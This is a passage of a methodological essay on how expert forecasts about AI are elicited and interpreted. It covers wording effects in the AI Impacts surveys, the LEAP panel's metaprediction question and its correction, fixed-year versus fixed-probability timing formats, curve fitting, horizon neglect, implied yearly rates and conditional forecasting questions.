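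The superforecasters' estimate was not very stable even on one scale. In a separate survey, their median for extinction through AI by 2100 was 0.225%, and the median among the 20% who best predicted other people's forecasts was 0.088%. The 0.38% figure is therefore better read as "somewhere below 1%". For risks this small, an elicitor can show experts each answer in both forms, such as "0.4%, or 1 in 250", and let them revise it before recording it.

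### Tasks or occupations

Describing the event differently can change the answers even when the scale stays the same. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,714 respondents forecast when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which produced the 2047 forecast. Another 774 forecast when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups forecast feasibility, not adoption.

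| | 10% chance, 2023 survey | 50% chance, 2023 survey | 50% chance, 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| All occupations | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the years in the second row should be no later than those in the first. At the 50% level, however, they are 69 years later in the 2023 survey and 104 years later in the 2022 survey. These dates reflect what researchers thought at the time and go out of date quickly. The figure for occupations moved by 48 years between those two surveys. But Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in each of 2016, 2022 and 2023.

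The cause of the difference is unknown, because the two versions of the question differed in more than one word. Only the respondents who forecast tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. If the others expected a war or a collapse, they had a reason to give later dates. The respondents who forecast occupations also had to estimate first when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. They most often named computer and mathematical work, the category that includes their own jobs.

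That preliminary thinking could produce a large gap. The effect Tversky and Koehler proposed would work in reverse here, because a single exception rules out "all occupations". Someone who has just pictured a surgeon and then searched for the hardest job to automate has several possible exceptions in mind, while a respondent who only reads "every task" may picture typical tasks and forget the difficult ones. If so, the later dates could be the more careful ones, although they could equally come from dwelling too long on hard cases.

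Some people deny that the two events are the same. The institute's researcher who replied to Bouchard thought people could reasonably dispute whether tasks and occupations are equivalent, and Grace and colleagues call the relationship debatable. A job might require judgment about which tasks to do and when, and some respondents may not count that judgment as a task. This could justify a gap of a few years, but it is much harder to see how it could justify seven decades if machines can already do every task better and more cheaply than people.

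### Extinction with and without a cause

The same survey asked about extinction in several ways. One version asked for the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. Another asked for the probability that this would happen because humans were unable to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable.

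If different random groups answered each version, as was usual in this survey, chance differences between the groups could explain the result. But the 2022 survey had the same two medians in the same order, which makes chance less likely. The pattern resembles the Linda experiment, because the question about a loss of control gives respondents a story of how extinction could happen, while "advances in AI" leaves them to think of one.

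The doubling of the median exaggerates the effect, however. Most people who answer such questions choose round numbers, and few answers fall between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from one to the other once half the respondents answer 10% or more. Across the versions, the share who did so ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%. A change of wording that doubled the median therefore changed this share by at most about one respondent in seven. If a survey report gives this share as well as the median, readers can more easily tell a small shift from a large one.

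A third version added a horizon of 100 years, and the median was 5%, the same as with no horizon. The two medians are consistent, since the respondents may have thought that AI would destroy humanity within a century or not at all. Or they may have ignored the horizon. A single direct estimate from each person can't distinguish the two explanations.

All three versions combine extinction with loss of power, so their medians aren't comparable with the tournament's. An expert who thinks AI will probably take control but leave people alive could truthfully give a high probability in the survey and a low one in the tournament. When two published figures for "AI extinction risk" differ, a reader should first check whether the experts were asked about the same outcome.

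### Asking what a panel will say

When an event is hard to define precisely enough to score, an elicitor can ask a metaprediction question instead. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked such questions of its standing panel, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. The panel began in June 2025 and is due to run for at least three years, with roughly monthly surveys of five or six questions each. The first three surveys included 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

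The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year and adds prizes for accuracy and for well-argued reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, or roughly eight minutes a question, including time spent writing reasons. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement long concerned about AI risk, made up 28% of respondents but only 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents less weight to correct for this, and the overall results hardly changed.

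One question in the first survey described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days, and it can write novels good enough for mainstream publishers. In the rapid one, no freelance software engineer can outperform it, and a single AI agent can write a prize-winning novel and negotiate the film contract. The institute asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the progress made. It plans to resolve the question by asking the panel to choose in December 2030.

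The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. In the first release of their paper, in November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported this as "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely resemble that scenario. But the experts had forecast a share of votes, not a probability. The table shows three imaginary experts who all expect 25% of the panel, on average, to choose "rapid". In this example, "moderate" gets more votes than "rapid" whenever fewer than half of the panel choose "rapid".

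| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that progress is rapid | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it is | 85% | 85% | 35% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | 10% | 22% | 15% |
| Expected share choosing "rapid" | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Chance that "rapid" is the most common choice | 20% | 5% | 0% |

The expected share is a weighted average, which for expert A is 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 10% = 25%. Experts B and C also arrive at 25%, but B thinks rapid progress is very unlikely and expects many panelists to be easily impressed, while C gives it even odds and expects the panel to be hard to convince. Nobody could work out their beliefs about AI from the 25% alone. If every panelist were certain to judge correctly, the share would be either 0% or 100%, so the expected share would equal the probability of rapid progress.

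Even expert A might not answer 25%, because the best answer depends on the scoring rule. Under squared error, which Murphy and colleagues use for forecasts of this type, the best answer is the average of the possible shares, 25%. Under absolute error, it is the median, which is 10% because expert A thinks there is an 80% chance that the share will be 10%. A respondent who doesn't know the rule, or who reports the most likely result, may therefore give a much lower number than the elicitor wants.

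Bouchard illustrated this with a question asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull, in Iceland, has erupted again. The percentage will be close to 0 or 100, so a respondent who gives an eruption a 51% chance might answer 100%, and one who gives it a 49% chance might answer 0%. If answers are scored by squared error, they should answer 51% and 49%, so the question can work for respondents who understand the scoring. Bouchard doubted that the institute had explained this to the respondents. Bouchard also compared the experts' answers to a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, which doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

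David Mathers, one of the panel's forecasters, admitted misreading the question as asking for the chance that a scenario would get the most votes. The pseudonymous writer titotal noted in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025) that the LEAP paper's footnotes had also described the question incorrectly. The scenario descriptions take up more than three pages and don't end with a reminder of what to estimate. Some respondents probably gave a share of votes, others the chance of a majority or plurality, and others their own probability of rapid progress. If so, the average of 23% mixes answers to different questions, and rewording the report cannot separate them.

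This kind of mistake is easy to make because surveys use percentages for probabilities, shares of experts and forecast scores. Murphy and colleagues also report that 23% of experts expect AI to have mastered FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. The number is the same by coincidence, but here it is the share of experts whose middle forecast was a score of at least 90%. An expert with a middle forecast of 80% wouldn't be counted, even though they could still give a score of 90% a substantial chance.

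### The defence and the correction

The institute defended the question's design but accepted that it had described the results badly. According to titotal, the institute's team argued that a forecast of the panel's verdict can be scored, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. The team also trusted the panel's collective judgment more than any one expert's. Ezra Karger gave the example of an expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens. That expert's own opinion is worthless, but they might still predict accurately what the others will say. Karger also said that the paper's main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence, so an error in one question had little effect on them.

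The argument about scoring is a good reason to ask a metaprediction question, but it doesn't justify leaving out the direct one. The same survey contained a direct question that the Forecasting Research Institute never intends to score, and the institute offered prizes for the best reasons instead of the most accurate forecasts. Experts estimated the probability that AI's impact on society by 2040 would reach each level of a scale, from a successful brand of windscreen wipers up to an event comparable to the rise of humans. On average, they gave 32% to an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. The institute evidently found the answers useful, since it asked the panel the same question again in 2026.

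titotal proposed asking for both kinds of answer. Experts would first give their own probability for each scenario. They would then give the chance that each would be the panel's most common choice, or the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid. The institute could score the later answers and still learn what the experts believe about AI. This would cost a few more minutes per expert, which seems a reasonable price for being able to interpret the result.

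By 2 December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected the paper to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It made the same change to *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel. The new wording is accurate, but it gives readers much less information about how likely experts think rapid progress is.

### Whether the scenarios influenced the answers

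Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves. The slow one already includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, and the question had no option for less progress. Respondents might have taken the slow scenario as the minimum that informed people expect and raised their forecasts accordingly. The institute's researcher replied that anyone who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that more scenarios would have made a long question longer. Some panelists even thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

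Later results suggest that the slow scenario was less ambitious than Bouchard believed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 33% on a difficult programming test by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. Even if the slow scenario was realistic, it could still have influenced the people who read it.

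Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, found the answers reassuring. Experts expected only 28% of the panel to choose "slow", so they apparently didn't regard it as an unusually high bar. Bouchard replied that if experts had expected 95% to choose "slow", someone could just as easily have concluded that they had seen through the framing. Bouchard's reasoning is right, because the answers to one version of a question can't show how much that version influenced them. Similarly, Grace and colleagues could not have discovered the gap between tasks and occupations by asking only about tasks.

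Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and Kuusela (2026) surveyed economists, people working on AI, superforecasters and the public, using the same scenarios but with a different question. They asked for the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice, and reminded respondents to allow for both uncertainty about AI and disagreement among experts. The answer is a true probability, though still not the probability of rapid progress. In an example from titotal, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. That expert should give "rapid" a 36% chance of being the panel's choice.

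Changing the question should lower the numbers for unlikely scenarios, because a few panelists may choose "rapid" whatever happens, which adds to its expected share of the vote without giving it much chance of coming first. The median expert in the new survey did give "rapid" only 10%, compared with 20% in the panel's first survey, even though Karger and Kuusela had shown respondents the panel's earlier average of about 22%.

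The question may not explain the difference, however. The panel's experts took a shortened version of the new survey in February 2026, and their median for "rapid" was still 20%. The larger share of economists in the new survey (57%, compared with 23% on the panel) doesn't explain it either, because economists also gave 10% in the new survey and 20% on the panel. The panelists may have remembered the earlier question and continued to think in shares of the vote, or the panel may attract people who expect faster progress. To find out, the institute would have to split new respondents at random between the two questions.

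## Asking about time: years, probabilities and several horizons

Two experts may both give an 80% chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all work before 2100, even if one expects this to happen around 2030 and the other around 2090. To find out when each expert expects it, a researcher can ask how likely it is to happen by specific years, or ask for the year by which its probability reaches a specific level.

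### Two ways to read one curve

Suppose an expert's cumulative probability curve, F, passes through 10% in 2031, 50% in 2045 and 90% in 2080. A fixed-year question about 2045 asks for F(2045), so the expert should answer 50%. A fixed-probability question about 50% asks for the year t at which F(t) = 0.5, so the expert should answer 2045, which describes the same point on the curve.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported the 2016 survey in the AI Impacts series in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They also argued that the two formats are logically equivalent, except that they sample different points on the curve. Yet the format affected respondents' answers to every question about timing, as it had in pilot studies.

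### The gap among AI researchers

The 2016 survey had 352 respondents, all machine-learning researchers. Some gave the probability that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people within 10, 25 and 50 years. Others gave the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. A regression in the paper's supplement, which controls for region, seniority, citations and gender, suggests that people who named years put the 50% point about 29% sooner than people who named probabilities (a coefficient of −0.34 on the logarithm of the number of years).

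The evidence for that figure is thin, with a p-value of 0.044. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) wrote in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that no statistical analysis supported a difference between the formats in 2016. The regression does support one, but it would not have settled the matter alone. The region where researchers earned their first degree had a much larger effect than format. Those with a first degree from North America put the 50% point almost three times as far away as those with one from Asia.

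The 2023 survey, with its two random halves, provides much stronger evidence. Grace and colleagues kept each person in one format for all the timing questions. For the question about tasks, the fixed years were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. (The other questions used 50 years instead of 40. The difference began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and later surveys kept it so that results would stay comparable.) Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the median answers before any processing:

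| Chance that machines can do every task | People asked for years | People asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | In 5 years | In 10 years |
| 30% | Not asked | In 20 years |
| 50% | In 20 years | In 40 years |
| 90% | In 50 years | Not reached within 40 years |

People asked for probabilities put the dates for a 10% and a 50% chance twice as far away as people asked for years did. The same thing happened with narrower questions. When asked for the probability that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, people gave a median answer of 50%. When asked for the year in which that chance would reach 50%, about 85% of people named 2043 or earlier.

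The gap is large compared with the changes these surveys are meant to detect. The two formats gave dates 17 years apart in 2023, while the combined 50% date for tasks moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. It is still fairly certain that the forecast moved earlier, because even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years away, was sooner than the combined 2022 forecast, 37 years away. The published date of 2047 is much less certain. It lies between about 2040 for one format and 2057 for the other, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate.

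### How three answers become a date

Each respondent gave only three points, and the two formats put those points at different places on the curve. To combine the responses, the surveys first fit a full curve to each person's three answers. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and climb towards 100%, and choose the one with the smallest sum of squared gaps from the answers. They then average everyone's curves year by year. The headline date is the year in which the average crosses 50%.

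A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through any two suitable points but usually not through three. Adamczewski found that when the fit is poor, the curve tends to match two of the answers almost exactly and miss the third, either the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The squared gap is small, but the chance that the event still hasn't happened by then falls by a factor of 500, from 10% to 0.02%. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

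These errors hardly affect the combined curve, which barely changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three answers. The flexible curves are clearly better for showing what individual experts believe.

Extrapolation is harder to avoid. When the 2023 survey asked for the probability that machines could do every occupation, the median answer for 50 years ahead, the last year in the question, was 10%. Most of these respondents therefore gave no answer near the 50% point, and the analysts had to extend the fitted curves far beyond the answers. The published date of 2116, 93 years after the survey, depends partly on those extensions. Other families of curves gave similar dates, which shows only that common curves behave alike over the extra decades.

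The method of averaging also matters because the experts disagree so much. Suppose one expert is sure that the system will arrive within ten years and another is sure that it never will. Their average probability is 50% from the tenth year on, although neither holds that view. Means of probabilities therefore rise slowly and stay below 100% for a long time, while medians rise more steeply. Averaging years is even worse. Grace and colleagues recorded answers such as "never" as 100 million years, so the mean answer for a 50% chance of automating every occupation is about 784,000 years, while the median is 70 years.

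Adamczewski prefers medians, but with very low confidence, and advises against reporting a single year. Combining the questions about tasks and occupations, Adamczewski gets a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. With two points on the curve, a reader can at least see that the experts are unsure.

### People who expect the event never to happen

Someone who thinks the system will never exist can easily answer a fixed-year question by giving 0% for every year. For a fixed-probability question, their only truthful answer is "never", and the same is true for anyone whose probability levels off below the specified value. The result then depends on how the elicitor treats that answer.

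Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and used only fixed-probability questions for their main forecasts. They treted any answer above 5,000 years as "never". Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 gave at least one such answer, and another 7 gave years in the wrong order or left blanks. The researchers left out all these answers because they could not fit a curve to them. Leaving out answers in the wrong order is reasonable, but leaving out "never" removes the latest forecasts and makes the group's forecast look earlier. For AI able to do 99% of human tasks, all 15 said "never". If the other 149 all gave usable answers, their median was at about the 46th percentile of the whole group. This effect on the median is small, but it grows with the share of sceptics and is larger for the 90% date.

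### A survey with no clear gap

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 when an AI system would have subjective experience, such as seeing or feeling pain. Each person answered in one of the two formats.

| | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a system existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
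| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year with a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the years in which the curves reached 50%. They found no significant difference between the formats (p = 0.882), which shows that the gap seen in the AI Impacts surveys doesn't appear with every question.

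The two formats still give inconsistent results at high probabilities. Researchers asked for the probability by 2100 gave 70%, while those asked for the year when the probability would reach 90% answered 2100. The gap is larger among US adults, who gave 60% by 2100 when asked for a probability but 90% by 2075 when asked for a year.

Much of this is probably because people asked for years could not answer "never", which Dreksler and colleagues note may have made their forecasts too early. In a separate question, the median US adult gave a 25% chance that AI will never have subjective experience. Someone who believes that thinks the chance of it ever happening is at most 75%, so they can't truthfully name a year by which it is 90% likely. If people in both formats held similar views, at least half of the adults asked for years had to contradict themselves to complete the survey. An elicitor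 can avoid this by first asking for the chance that the event ever happens, then asking for years only at probabilities below that chance.

### Why the formats disagree

Curve fitting can't be the main cause of the gap among AI researchers, since the gap is just as large in the raw answers.

Reluctance to give extreme answers is a more plausible cause. People who avoid 0% and 100% would give probabilities that are too high for early years and too low for late ones. The curve would be too flat but would still cross 50% in about the right place. The answers on subjective experience partly fit this, since the researchers who gave probabilities were relatively optimistic about 2034 and relatively cautious about 2100. The 2023 answers about tasks don't fit. While the other group put a 10% chance at five years and a 50% chance at twenty, people asked for probabilities gave only 10% for ten years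 ahead. These early probabilities were too low, whereas reluctance should have made them too high. Many respondents also used the ends of the scale. For retail salespeople, more than a quarter gave a probability of 100% for 50 years ahead.

Research on intervals points to a related cause. People can state a range that they are 90% sure will contain a quantity, or they can give probabilities for ranges the researcher has chosen. Hu and Simmons (2023) report that in earlier studies, people who gave probabilities expressed more uncertainty, and their intervals were more likely to contain the right answer. The two timing formats differ in a similar way, which could explain why the curves from fixed-year questions are so spread out. It doesn't explain why those curves are later, because a wider spread alone should move the 10% date earlier, and in 2023 the 10% date from those questions was five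 years later.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number in the question. A request for the year with a 90% chance implies that the chance will reach 90%, and a doubtful respondent may accept this and name an earlier year than their own beliefs support. The years in a fixed-year question could also act as anchors, if people take them as a hint about when experts expect the event. To test this, an elicitor could ask one random group about 10, 20 and 40 years and another about 20, 50 and 100. If the years don't act as anchors, the two groups' answers for 20 years should match. The accidental switch from 50 years to 40 can't serve as a test because the event also changed.

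A busy respondent asked for the year by which an event has an even chance of happening may instead give the single year in which it seems most likely. For an event that could happen soon but might take a century, the most likely year comes well before the even-chance year. In a gamma distribution with shape parameter 2, for example, an event whose most likely date is 20 years away has its even-chance date about 34 years away. This difference is close to the gap in 2023, but that doesn't show that respondents confused the two years. Asking some respondents for both would show whether they distinguish them.

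None of the surveys can separate these causes, and several may operate at once. Until one does, the safest design is to assign respondents to the formats at random and publish both dates next to the average. An elicitor who can use only one format has some reason to choose fixed years, because sceptics can answer them truthfully. But later dates are not necessarily more accurate, and a trend is meaningful only if every survey in it uses the same format.

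### Several horizons for one person

The fixed-year format of the AI Impacts surveys is also a multi-horizon design, because each person gives probabilities for three different years side by side. A cumulative probability can't fall over time, so if someone gives a lower probability for a later year, the elicitor can see at once that they have misunderstood.

Misunderstandings are fairly common. In 2023, 196 of the 2,778 participants gave probabilities that fell over time on at least one question. Seven of them also gave answers that added up to 100%. They had probably divided the probability among separate periods, as in an answer of 50%, 30% and 20% for 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues removed such answers. But a person who made the same mistake and wrote 10%, 30% and 60% would appear consistent, despite meaning that the event was certain within 40 years. The researchers removed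 rising answers like these only when the same person's answers to another question had fallen.

An elicitor can prevent most of this by adding "at any time up to and including that year" to the question. Drawing the curve and asking the expert whether it looks right also helps. Adamczewski notes that respondents to the AI Impacts surveys typed numbers into boxes and never saw the curves that analysts later drew from their answers.

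### Ignoring the length of the horizon

Giving a lower probability for a longer horizon is an obvious error. Giving nearly the same probability for every horizon is a less obvious one, and it may mean that the person judged how likely the event sounds without considering how long it has to happen.

The psychologist Barbara Mellers tested this in early 2012, when Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria seemed close to collapse. One random group of forecasters estimated the chance that Assad would fall within three months, and another estimated the chance that he would fall within six. Two separate groups of superforecasters did the same.

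| | Within three months | Within six months | Six months at a constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

The last column shows what the three-month answer implies for six months if the risk stays the same. A 15% chance of falling in the first three months leaves an 85% chance of survival, so the chance of surviving all six is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%. The superforecasters came close to this without seeing the other version of the question. The regular forecasters' answers imply that if Assad survived three months, the risk over the next three would drop from 40% to less than 2%. That could make sense if the outcome depended on a single decisive battle, but not in a civil war with no end in sight. Assad remained in power until December 2024, though one outcome can't show who judged the risk better. This question was an unusually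 clear case of forecasters neglecting the horizon. On Mellers's other questions, regular forecasters paid some attention to it, though too little.

Daniel Kahneman had predicted the result from a more general error. When people are asked how much they would pay to save birds from oil ponds, they offer about the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, because they picture one dying bird. In a class published by Edge (2015), Philip Tetlock linked the Assad question to this research and to conjunction errors like the one in the Linda problem. In all three cases, people respond to what they can picture and neglect how much the question covers.

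The regular forecasters' averages of 40% and 41% break no rule of probability. In another session of the class, Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, suggested a similar check for very rare events. If a person gives the same chance of being paralysed in a car accident in the next week as in the next year, something is wrong with their judgment. Equal answers would be coherent if the person were going to stop travelling after a week, but everyone knows that they won't. Nobody has comparable knowledge about AI, so an elicitor who sees a flat curve should ask for the reason before treating it as an error. An expert's curve might be flat after 2035, for example, because they think that either the system will arrive by then or the whole approach will fail.

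Asking each expert about several years reduces this kind of neglect but also hides it, because someone who sees 2030, 2050 and 2100 together knows that the probabilities ought to rise and can raise them without thinking about AI at all. Elicitors should therefore give different years to different random groups, as Mellers did, if they want to know whether experts consider the horizon, and give all the years to everyone if they want a usable curve.

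### Nearer dates change the later answers

Adding horizons can also change people's forecasts for the last one. The evidence comes from forecasts of quantities such as share prices, where people give an interval they are, say, 90% sure will contain the result. These intervals are usually too narrow. According to *Unpacking the Future*, 90% intervals tend to contain the result only 50% to 60% of the time.

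Jain, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) ran laboratory and field experiments, some with professionals forecasting in their own area, in which people were reminded of earlier dates before forecasting for a later one. For example, someone forecasting three months ahead would first be reminded of the one-month and two-month points. This made their interval for three months wider, and on average such intervals came closer to containing the result as often as they should. The effect appeared with different ways of asking for the forecast, and even one intermediate step helped substantially.

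A wider interval isn't always better, since an interval from zero to infinity always contains the right answer but is useless. Jain and colleagues therefore also scored the forecasts in a way that penalises width, and the unpacked ones still did better. This is good evidence for adding intermediate dates to forecasts over a few months, but the effect could be weaker or stronger over several decades. A wider interval for a share price also doesn't translate directly into a higher or lower probability that AI will outperform people by 2050.

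The result means that asking about several horizons can itself affect the answers. If a panel is asked about 2050 alone one year, and about 2030, 2040 and 2050 the next, its answer for 2050 may change even if nobody has learned anything new about AI. A repeated survey should keep the same horizons or, if it changes them, use both the old and new sets side by side for one round.

### The yearly rates behind a curve

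A rising curve can still contain claims that its author has never considered. The elicitor can bring them out by converting it into yearly rates, where each rate is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened before. If the probability is P₁ at one horizon and P₂ at a horizon n years later, and the rate is constant in between, then

yearly rate = 1 − [(1 − P₂) / (1 − P₁)]^(1/n)

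The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for example, asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that the superforecasters' medians were 1%, 20.5% and 74.8%. Between 2030 and 2050, the chance that Bostrom hasn't yet affirmed it falls from 99% to 79.5%, a ratio of 0.803. The twentieth root of 0.803 is 0.989, so the yearly rate is about 1.1%. The table gives the rates for all three periods, along with those for the tournament's experts, whose medians were 3%, 45.5% and 85%.

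| Period | Superforecasters, per year | Experts, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to 2030 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 2.3% | 2.5% |

The superforecasters' three probabilities are consistent with one another. They also imply that if AGI still doesn't exist in 2050, it will be about 18 times as likely to arrive in any one year after that as in a year of the 2020s, though nobody asked the forecasters about yearly rates. This could be right if progress accumulates and each decade starts closer to the goal. But after 28 more years of failed effort, someone might reasonably conclude that the problem was harder than it looked and lower the rate. A constant rate that ends at the same 74.8% in 2100 would give about 13% by 2030 and 39% by 2050, which is a very different forecast for anyone making plans now.

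The two groups' rates are almost the same after 2050, so the experts' higher figure for 2100 comes almost entirely from the years before then. A debate about the second half of the century would not have addressed their main disagreement.

Only 27 to 32 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts answered, with slightly different numbers for each year, so the rates describe a composite rather than any one person. The forecasts date from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, and are now useful as an illustration but not as a guide to AGI.

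In a survey after the tournament, 78 of the same superforecasters gave a median of 13% for AGI by 2070, lower than the tournament's median of 20.5% for 2050. These answers would break the rule for later horizons if both questions described the same event, but their definitions of AGI differed. The survey required AI to be a cheap and full substitute for human labour, or to transform the world to a similar degree, and Bostrom might well recognise AGI before that. The survey also offered no reward for accuracy. The gap could come from the definition, less effort or a format effect, and we can't tell which from the published medians.

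The yearly rate implied by experts' answers can also fall over time. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median chance of explosive technological progress was 20% within two years of machines being able to do every task, and 80% within thirty. That is about 11% a year for the first two years and 5% a year afterwards. A falling rate makes sense here, because if explosive progress hasn't happened after two years, something is probably holding it back.

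The idea also works for quantities. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Task length means the time a human expert would need, and it stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, and gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. These medians imply that the length will double in about seven months, but that the next doubling will take two and a half years or more. Progress would therefore have to slow by a factor of four or more as soon as 2026 ends. Some experts may believe that, but it seems more likely that most answered the two questions separately and never compared them. During the survey, METR added a new model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, with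 more than seven months of the year left.

After collecting the curve, an elicitor can use such calculations to ask the expert, for example, "Your answers imply about a 20% chance in the 2050s if it hasn't happened by 2050. Is that what you believe?" An expert who says no can then change whichever number seems wrong.

### The panel's even-chance year

In the same survey, the question about whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists combined the two timing formats. It asked for the probability that this will happen within the century, and then for years, assuming that it does. The median answers, converted earlier into an unconditional curve, imply about a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by the late 2050s.

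With an 80% chance for the century, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 50% ÷ 80%, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so a straight line between them puts the even-chance year in the middle of 2057. A constant yearly rate gives almost the same date. The exact shape of the curve matters little, because the even-chance year must fall between 2050 and 2065.

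Yearly rates should be calculated from the unconditional curve, because the conditional curve has to reach 100% by 2100, so its rates climb steeply towards the end of the century for a reason unrelated to AI. The panel's unconditional rates are about 1.7% a year until 2039, 2.6% until 2050, 2.7% until 2065 and 2% after that. They vary much less over time than the tournament superforecasters' rates.

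These figures are approximate, because the product of two group medians can differ from the median of the experts' own products. The two match if the experts rank in the same order on both questions, with those most confident about this century also expecting AGI soonest. That seems plausible but isn't guaranteed. The institute has the individual answers, so it could multiply each expert's two answers and publish the median of the products.

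Even then, 2057 would be the year by which the panel is 50% likely to have agreed that AGI exists. An expert who expects the system in 2045 and thinks colleagues will take five years to accept it should answer 2050. The institute's summary adds a smaller uncertainty by giving two standards. The main text requires AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote describes AI that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. The footnote's standard is harder to meet, so a reader who applies the panel's dates to it will expect such a system too early.

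## Asking what follows under stated conditions

An official who knows when experts expect AI to outperform people at nearly all work still doesn't know what they think would happen next. One expert may expect mass unemployment, while another expects little change beyond better software. An elicitor can find out by stating a condition and asking what would follow if it came true. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) supports asking such questions because people can look at the same measurements of AI's ability to do AI research and still disagree about what they imply. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute studied the subject in a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters.

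### Building the question

The condition should be worded as precisely as the outcome and have its own, earlier deadline, as in "If a company is selling the system by the end of 2030, how likely is it that US unemployment exceeds 10% at some point before 2040?" The expert should answer as if they had just read in the news that the condition came true, and consider what else that implies. For example, if the system is on sale by 2030, computer chips probably stayed affordable and governments probably didn't halt the research.

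To link the answer to an unconditional forecast, the elicitor also needs the probability of the condition and a forecast for the case where it fails. For a quantity such as economic growth, the rule of total probability becomes

average overall = P(A) × average if A + P(not A) × average if not A

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters of US growth in 2030.

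| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI progress | 40% | 10% |
| Average growth if progress is rapid | 8% | 6% |
| Average growth if it isn't | 2% | 2.4% |
| Average growth overall | 4.4% | 2.76% |

A's overall forecast is 0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 2% = 4.4%, and B's is 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 2.4% = 2.76%. If B accepted A's 40% chance of rapid progress, B's forecast would rise to 3.84%, closing most of the gap. Accepting A's growth figures but keeping the 10% would instead lower B's forecast to 2.6% and widen the gap. A and B should therefore discuss how fast AI will advance. If they had given only their overall forecasts, they might have argued about economics instead.

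### What economists expect from rapid progress

For the real survey, Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 completed a questionnaire that took about eight hours. After removing people who didn't meet their criteria, they had 69 economists and 52 AI experts from industry and think tanks. Thirty-eight superforecasters and 401 members of the public also took part. The economists who replied were more junior and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and region.

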